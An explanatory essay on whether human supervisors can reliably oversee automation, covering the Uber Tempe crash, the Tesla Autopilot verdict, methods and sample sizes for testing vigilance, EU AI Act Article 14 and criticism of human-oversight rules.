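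Uber had built in the one-second delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that were not there, and braking hard for them would have been dangerous. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her during that second. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

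### What the operator could see and expect

The NTSB's investigators visited the crash site at the same time of night and found that people could see much further than the video from the car's forward-facing cameras suggests. Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there, so the test doesn't show when an ordinary driver would have noticed a pedestrian.

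Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet that controlled the test software, but its log shows no interaction at that time. Her personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The camera recorded her gaze but not what she was looking at, so the evidence that she wasn't watching the road is stronger than the evidence that she was watching television.

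The operator had little reason from experience to expect a crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had trained her to watch for jaywalkers and had banned phones, but it seldom checked whether operators followed the rules. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of her before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017.

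That autumn, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator had noted unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that the new tablet made this easy enough for the driver to do alone. The change let Uber run more cars, but it removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to the driver using a phone.

### Testing what could have prevented the crash

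The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and 243 feet (74 metres) before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. This estimate seems slightly too strict, apparently because it subtracts the whole braking time from the time to impact, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at constant speed. At the deceleration the police calculated, the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph, so the driver had about 2.7 seconds to start braking.

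That is probably enough for somebody who is watching the road and ready to act. But in the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, 28 per cent of drivers whose eyes were on the road still hit the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. An attentive operator would have had a good chance of saving Herzberg but might still have hit her.

Investigators can test changes to the machine in the same way. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, without the delay, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Removing the delay alone would have helped much less than recognising her earlier.

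The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. However, a British research organisation, Thatcham Research, tested a standard car on a track and found it either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

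Nobody can simulate what a second operator would have done. The NTSB considered a second operator an extra layer of safety, but in Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many automation errors as individuals. A colleague might have helped more by discouraging phone use than by detecting the hazard.

### Findings, recommendations and hindsight

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

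The NTSB's statement of probable cause concerns one person, but all six of its recommendations went to organisations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It also asked the US road safety regulator to require and evaluate safety reports from companies testing automated cars, and Arizona to approve such tests only after experts had reviewed a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. The recommendations are probably a better guide to preventing the next crash than the statement of cause, because the next crash would involve a different operator.

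People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, which is called *hindsight bias*. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about obscure historical events. Those who were told the outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

People also judge the same decision more harshly when its outcome is worse. In 1991 Robert Caplan and two colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where a patient had been harmed. Some read a version in which the harm was temporary, and others read an otherwise identical version in which it was permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

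David Woods, Sidney Dekker and colleagues argue in their 2010 book *Behind Human Error* that "human error" is a label people apply once they know the outcome. In their view, an investigation should start from the error and explain it. People usually do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and focus of attention. An investigator who concludes that an operator should have looked up has described what would have worked, but not why the operator looked down. Blaming only the pilots for the first 737 MAX crash would have left MCAS unchanged.

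The same reasoning applies to Herzberg. The NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgement, but the central reservation also had brick paving that looked like a footpath to the road, beside signs prohibiting crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

Hindsight can also distort judgements about companies. Uber had a reason for dropping the second operator, even though the decision looks reckless now. It is fairer to judge the company by what it knew before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its infrequent video checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber therefore knew that operators were using phones, and its cameras could have shown how many, so criticising it for not checking more often does not depend on hindsight.

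### Individual responsibility and the criminal case

Explaining why someone acted does not excuse the action. Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She chose to do this repeatedly, and she knew the rule against phones. In a separate statement on the crash, Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote more generally that everyone has some responsibility for intentional acts that affect their own safety.

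In testimony to the US Senate after the Tempe crash, the NTSB linked the large majority of road deaths to human error, including decisions to drive while impaired, distracted or tired. The driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash had been drinking. The lack of a better driver monitor did not cause that, although one might have prevented the deaths.

Punishment is most useful for influencing choices that people make before anything goes wrong. The threat of punishment may stop someone from drinking before a drive or starting a video during one, but it can't make people better at noticing a rare failure after an hour of uneventful watching.

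To separate individual fault from organisational fault, investigators can use the *substitution test*, popularised by the psychologist James Reason. They consider whether a similar person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same position. The 18 known phone violations show that Vasquez was not the only operator to break the rule, but Uber checked too rarely to show how common this was. If many operators did use their phones, that would be further evidence against Uber's management, but it would not clear the operators.

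Prosecutors treated Uber and the operator, Vasquez, differently. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. LAist reports that her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame and that a crash was inevitable with only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. Both had a point, since watching the road was her job and Uber had organised that job in a way that made failure likely.

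### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

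Elish's examples include Three Mile Island. In a front-page headline less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. The operators had cut the flow of cooling water because their instruments misled them. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had identified the manufacturer's fault before the story became public. Blame is more likely to be misplaced straight after a dramatic accident, when people can see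 the operator but not how the system works.

The early reaction to the Tempe crash fits this pattern. The city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator. News programmes repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down. The log of the software's changing classifications of Herzberg came out later.

But Vasquez did have some control. She could brake and steer at any time, she had a clear view of the road, and an attentive person would probably have had time to act. She couldn't control the software, the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to have her work alone. The term "moral crumple zone" therefore fits a public account that mentioned only her phone, but it fits poorly with the NTSB's findings, which faulted both her and the company. It partly fits the criminal case, because her conduct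 justified some penalty but only she was penalized.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Elish wrote about public blame, not legal liability. A civil case against a carmaker can show whether courts also leave the blame with the driver.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and injured Dillon Angulo.

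Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the last two claims and let a jury decide the others. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, one of the design arguments was that drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads it was not built to handle, such as the two-lane road where McGee crashed.

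Tesla maintained that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame, and has also said that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. McGee admitted to driving unsafely but testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the judge did not consider him automatically solely responsible because of this admission. The judge also noted that owners might have struggled to find Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

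In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million in total compensation. The punitive damages were added to that third, so Tesla owed far more than its share of the compensation.

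Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the plaintiffs had responded that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. On 9 November, Tesla was still arguing that the appeals court should throw out the verdict because the driver was reckless, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Several business groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

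If the verdict stands, it will show that a manufacturer can be held partly responsible even when the driver was distracted. The jury still assigned most of the responsibility to McGee, which is reasonable because he took his eyes off the road at that speed. But one case can't establish how juries usually decide. Marquette University Law School notes that in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. The jury in the Key Largo case may have been more willing to hold Tesla responsible because the victims were bystanders who had not chosen to rely on the car.

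### What accident records leave out

Accident reports explain individual failures well, but they give a biased picture of human supervision because they leave out most of the automation failures that supervisors catch. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the software warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. Investigators know about that successful takeover only because a fatal crash followed on the same trip.

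Counting successful interventions can also cause problems. California requires companies testing automated cars to report how often the automation disengages. The NTSB cites the criticism that a company could improve its figures by making the software carry on when it should hand over control.

Crash totals also mean little without *exposure*, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. The figures in this table are invented.

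| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes with automation on | 300 | 60 |
| Miles driven with automation on | 600 million | 60 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of its crashes that the company learns about | 90% | 30% |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.56 | 3.3 |

A has five times as many reported crashes as B, but B's cars crash six times as often per mile. Even a per-mile comparison would need to account for road type, because automation used mainly on motorways should have fewer crashes per mile than cars on city streets.

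Differences in reporting can make it hard to compare carmakers' crash records in the United States. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain serious crashes in which partial automation was on shortly before impact, but a company can report only the crashes it learns about. When the NTSB investigated the two BlueCruise crashes, it found that Ford's system for collecting data from its cars did not directly transmit signs of a crash such as airbag deployment. Carmakers also differed in how many incidents they reported and where their information came from, and the NTSB concluded that the federal data are probably incomplete. A carmaker with good data collection may therefore appear more dangerous than one that hears about few of its crashes.

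The United States also has no federal requirement for cars to record what partial automation was doing. Police at a crash may be unable to tell whether it was on, had warned the driver or had just switched itself off. If the car did not store that information, later investigators may have only the driver's memory, which can be wrong, as the Tempe tablet log showed.

Estimating how risky a behaviour is requires data on safe trips as well as crash records, however good those records are. To estimate how much phone use raised the risk of a crash at Uber, researchers would need to know how often operators used phones on trips that ended safely. They could have estimated this from a random sample of those trips, using footage from Uber's inward-facing cameras.

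## Testing whether supervision works

Footage of ordinary trips could have shown how often Uber's operators used their phones, but not how well they would respond to a failure, because the automation failed on few of those trips. Researchers usually have to cause a failure themselves to find that out.

### Running a test

A test needs a specific claim about what the supervisor will do. Researchers at the University of York, for example, treat the constant vigilance that Tesla's Autopilot requires of drivers as a design assumption, and ask whether research on human performance supports it. Suppose a chemical company relies on its operators to notice within ten minutes that a level sensor has frozen at a normal reading while the tank keeps filling. The company can test this claim because it specifies a failure, a response and a deadline.

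The company should choose realistic failures, which it can find by checking incident records from its own and similar plants and by asking experienced staff what else could go wrong. A realistic failure includes its side effects. Boeing's tests of MCAS left out the many other alarms that, as van Paassen and colleagues point out, came with the real failures. So in the company's test, the frozen reading should also reach every alarm and controller that uses that sensor.

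The *participants* should resemble the real supervisors in training, experience and workload. Most experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis on degrees of automation used students. George and colleagues recruited their 24 drivers from students and researchers at Delft University of Technology and present their results as preliminary evidence for a method, not as general findings about drivers. The chemical company can test its own operators, preferably from every shift and not only volunteers.

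Participants then need time to get used to automation that works. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman asked people to detect a single automation failure during a half-hour session. When the monitoring was complex or people had other tasks, they were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. Laboratories can't reproduce months of trouble-free work, but employers can test people who have already experienced it.

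The failure should surprise the operators. The company could present the session as a trial of a new display, provided that operators have agreed to take part in studies without being told everything in advance, and that they get a full explanation afterwards.

The researchers should record when each operator first looked at a reading that could expose the fault, when they noticed the fault, what they did and whether the tank overflowed. An operator may notice the fault after four minutes and then close the wrong valve. The share of operators who responded safely before the deadline is a better main measure than the average response time, which leaves out anyone who never noticed.

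Asking people how ready they felt can't replace these measurements. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia. Drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than when driving themselves.

Finally, the results need a baseline. Some operators could control the tank by hand when the same sensor freezes. If they miss the failure as often as those supervising the automation, automation is probably not the cause and the plant needs a better instrument. A group with no failure would show how often operators intervene when nothing is wrong.

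### Only the first failure is a surprise

After the first failure, participants know that the automation can fail and that the researchers may be testing them, so they check it more often and respond faster. In the driving experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took over about one second sooner the second time than the first.

Suppose operators miss 30 per cent of first failures and 5 per cent of later ones. If each operator faces ten failures, the average miss rate is 7.5 per cent. A company that used this average to predict how often operators would miss the next failure after a year without failures would expect only a quarter of the actual misses.

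Researchers often randomise the order of the conditions they compare, such as two warning designs. This spreads the effect of learning fairly evenly between the designs, so the comparison remains useful. It doesn't restore the surprise of a first failure, so the measured miss rates for both designs will still be too low.

However, a repeated failure can still be hard to handle. In Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear simulator study, each crew met a stuck relief valve in four scenarios, yet some crews never found the remedy, and the time it took varied widely. Repetition is more of a problem when the hard part is noticing the failure than when it is working out what to do.

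### How many people a test needs

If only the first failure counts, each participant provides a single result. Proving that misses are rare then takes a lot of people.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people all detect the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, a test needs enough people that this chance is no more than 5 per cent when *p* is 0.01. That takes at least 299 people, all of whom must detect the failure. Dividing three by the rate to be ruled out gives roughly the number of people needed.

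| Miss rate to rule out | Participants needed if nobody misses | Participants needed if one person misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even a good arrangement can fail such a test. If the true miss rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, the chance that all 299 people detect the failure is only 22 per cent. The researchers should therefore plan for a larger group and decide beforehand how many misses they will accept.

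Small studies fall far short of these numbers. If all eight crews in a simulator experiment detect a failure, the result rules out only miss rates above about 31 per cent. With 24 drivers, that limit is about 12 per cent.

It takes far fewer than 300 drivers to show that an arrangement is bad. In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 attentive drivers crashed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that crash rate is about 19 to 39 per cent, which is high enough to reject the idea that watching the road reliably prevents crashes. Comparing two bad arrangements takes more drivers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new warning cuts the crash rate from 28 to 14 per cent, researchers need about 130 drivers in each group.

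A chemical company with 40 operators has too few staff to run the 1 per cent test alone. If all 40 succeed, it can rule out only miss rates above about 7 per cent. It could pool results with similar plants, or add an automatic high-level switch so that it doesn't rely on the operators alone. If operators miss 7 per cent of automation failures and the switch fails one time in 100, independently of them, the tank overflows in fewer than one in 1,000 automation failures. The switch needs a separate sensor from the one that froze, or both protections may fail together.

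### The failures researchers choose

A large experiment can still be misleading if it tests the wrong kind of failure. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and matched 93 failures to Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy. According to the passage that Skraaning and Jamieson quote, 82 studies (88 per cent) used interaction breakdowns in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Another 22 used takeovers that an elementary failure could have caused, and only two used systemic failures.

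The percentages are of the 93 classified failures, not of all 164 studies. The three counts add up to 106, so some studies apparently belong to more than one class. The quoted passage also gives the 22 studies as 20 per cent, but 22 is nearly 24 per cent of 93.

The review partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson's suggestion that experimenters almost always use a sudden, unexplained loss of function. But the classes are hard to tell apart. If a car silently stops steering, one reader may call it an elementary failure and another a hidden change of mode. The shortage of systemic failures in experiments is more troubling, because the 737 MAX crashes and Air Transat Flight 236 both involved them.

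Kanaan and Donmez suggest that researchers may have to guess how new automation will fail, lack the resources to build better scenarios, or choose what is convenient. Some research questions also don't need varied failures. Still, researchers have studied the same few takeover scenarios many times. Joost de Winter and colleagues estimated in 2021 that researchers had published at least 200 experiments of this type.

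Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, has a different criticism of the research, including his own. Experiments typically present a fixed number of failures at random moments, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when. In the aviation and defence settings Loft has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced people learn to predict when they will have to step in.

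Tests in which the automation fails at random may make people look worse at supervising it than they are in practice. A car's camera might work poorly when the sun is low. The car's owner can learn to watch more closely at sunset, but a participant whose simulated car misses one pedestrian in ten at random has no such pattern to learn. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, found that drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner when cues outside the car warned of a failure.

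Loft also wants more studies of single, rare failures, but admits that this conflicts with studying how people learn patterns of failure, since they can't learn a pattern from failures they never see. Researchers could do both by letting participants experience small lapses over several sessions, such as slight drifting in low sun. Half the participants could then face a serious failure in low sun, and the other half the same failure under a cloudy sky. Comparing the two groups would show how much the learned pattern helps, and the cloudy group's responses would show what happens when it doesn't apply.

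### Simulators, test tracks, field records and live drills

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How people respond to dangerous failures under controlled conditions | Participants know that nobody can get hurt |
| Test track | How people respond in a real vehicle | Participants may expect the staff to protect them |
| Field records | What people do in ordinary use over months or years | Serious failures are rare, and missed ones may leave no record |
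| Drill on a live system | How staff perform during their normal work | Organisers can use only failures they can make harmless |

Most research on drivers uses the first method. The AAA Foundation's *Human Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* identified nearly 100 articles on how cars should prompt drivers to intervene. Most of the designs were for conditional automation (Level 3) and were tested in a simulator or laboratory. There is less evidence on whether drivers of today's partly automated cars notice a problem without a prompt.

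Field records don't depend on an artificial setting. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the reports that companies testing automated cars in California filed for 2022 and 2023, which include records of when test drivers took over. Such reports can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't, and they cover test drivers rather than ordinary owners.

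Studying rare failures also requires a lot of driving. If a serious silent failure happens once in 100,000 hours, observing 300 of them would take 30 million hours, or a year of use by 150,000 drivers who each use the system for 200 hours. A large carmaker may have that many customers. But a car that doesn't detect its own failure won't log it, so the carmaker would have to find these cases another way, such as by looking for sudden corrections by the driver.

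Safe-D (2021), a US university research programme on transport safety, combined a simulator experiment on silent failures with records of crashes and near-crashes in everyday driving. The simulator lets researchers study failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, and the records help them judge whether people in the simulator brake and steer as drivers do on the road.

Airport security tests screeners with live drills. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and then tells the screener that the weapon was artificial. This lets managers measure detection rates during normal shifts with real queues. But screeners see artificial weapons far more often than real ones, so they have more reason to expect a weapon in the image than a pilot has to expect a false airspeed reading. The measured rate applies to screeners who get regular drills, and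 would probably fall if the drills stopped.

Some software companies test recovery in a similar way. Netflix built a tool called Chaos Monkey that switches off some of its working servers at random during office hours, when engineers are there to respond. The risk is reasonable because other servers can take over. An airline can't freeze the speed sensors of an aircraft full of passengers, so it has to use a simulator.

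Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was close to a live drill, and surprised each of more than 1,000 testers only once. Online work makes it affordable to test how so many people respond to the first failure they see. A company could run the same test on its own programmers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for *high-risk* AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and medical devices. The provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

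- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state

For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate checks should work better than two people watching together, but both checkers may still make the same mistake if each sees the machine's match first.

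The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

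A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Some overseers could therefore work for years with systems that the rules don't cover.

The Act also leaves cars, aircraft and trains mainly to their own safety laws, so Article 14 doesn't directly govern autopilots or partly automated cars. The 2026 changes moved machinery into this group too (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must write the high-risk requirements, including those on oversight, into the machinery rules.

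Article 14 covers much of what a supervisor needs, but it sets no detection rate and does not require anyone to test real overseers with a failure. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without knowing whether anyone would press the button in time. The warning alone may do little, since a similar one in Skitka's experiment did not reduce omission errors.

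### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in a 2022 article that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Having a named overseer then makes a faulty system seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool that would be too risky to use without oversight, and blame the overseer when the tool fails.

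Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

The objection is persuasive where nobody has tested the overseer. But it would go too far as an argument against all human oversight, because some supervisors catch the machine's errors, as the crew did on the Lion Air flight the night before the crash. Green makes the narrower proposal that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. Article 14 would come closer to this if regulators read "effectively" as requiring such evidence.

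### Evidence that an overseer can do the job

Good evidence that supervision works would come from people like the real overseers, working at their normal pace with their normal tools, and would cover the failures that matter most. It would also show that decisions are better with an overseer than without one. A high detection rate can't establish this, because overseers also reverse correct decisions.

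Suppose an AI system recommends decisions on 100,000 benefit claims and gets 1,000 wrong. Overseers correct 600 of these errors but wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the 99,000 correct recommendations. This leaves 400 + 990 = 1,390 wrong decisions, more than the system made without review, even though the overseers caught 60 per cent of its errors. If all errors are equally harmful, the overseers help only if they wrongly reverse less than about 0.6 per cent of the correct recommendations.

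The agency could measure both rates by adding claims with known answers to the ordinary queue and removing them before anyone receives a decision. Caseworkers already encounter errors in their daily work, so the agency can test the same caseworker many times without the first-failure problem, as long as the added errors are about as rare as the real ones. It should also check whether caseworkers have enough time for each claim and whether managers discourage them from disagreeing with the system, because supervision only works if caseworkers can act on the errors they see.

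The agency would have to repeat the test after major changes to the system and at regular intervals, since the overseers' skills and habits will change too. If the overseers fail, the agency can give them more time or better information and test them again. Until they pass, the agency should judge the system as if it had no human oversight.
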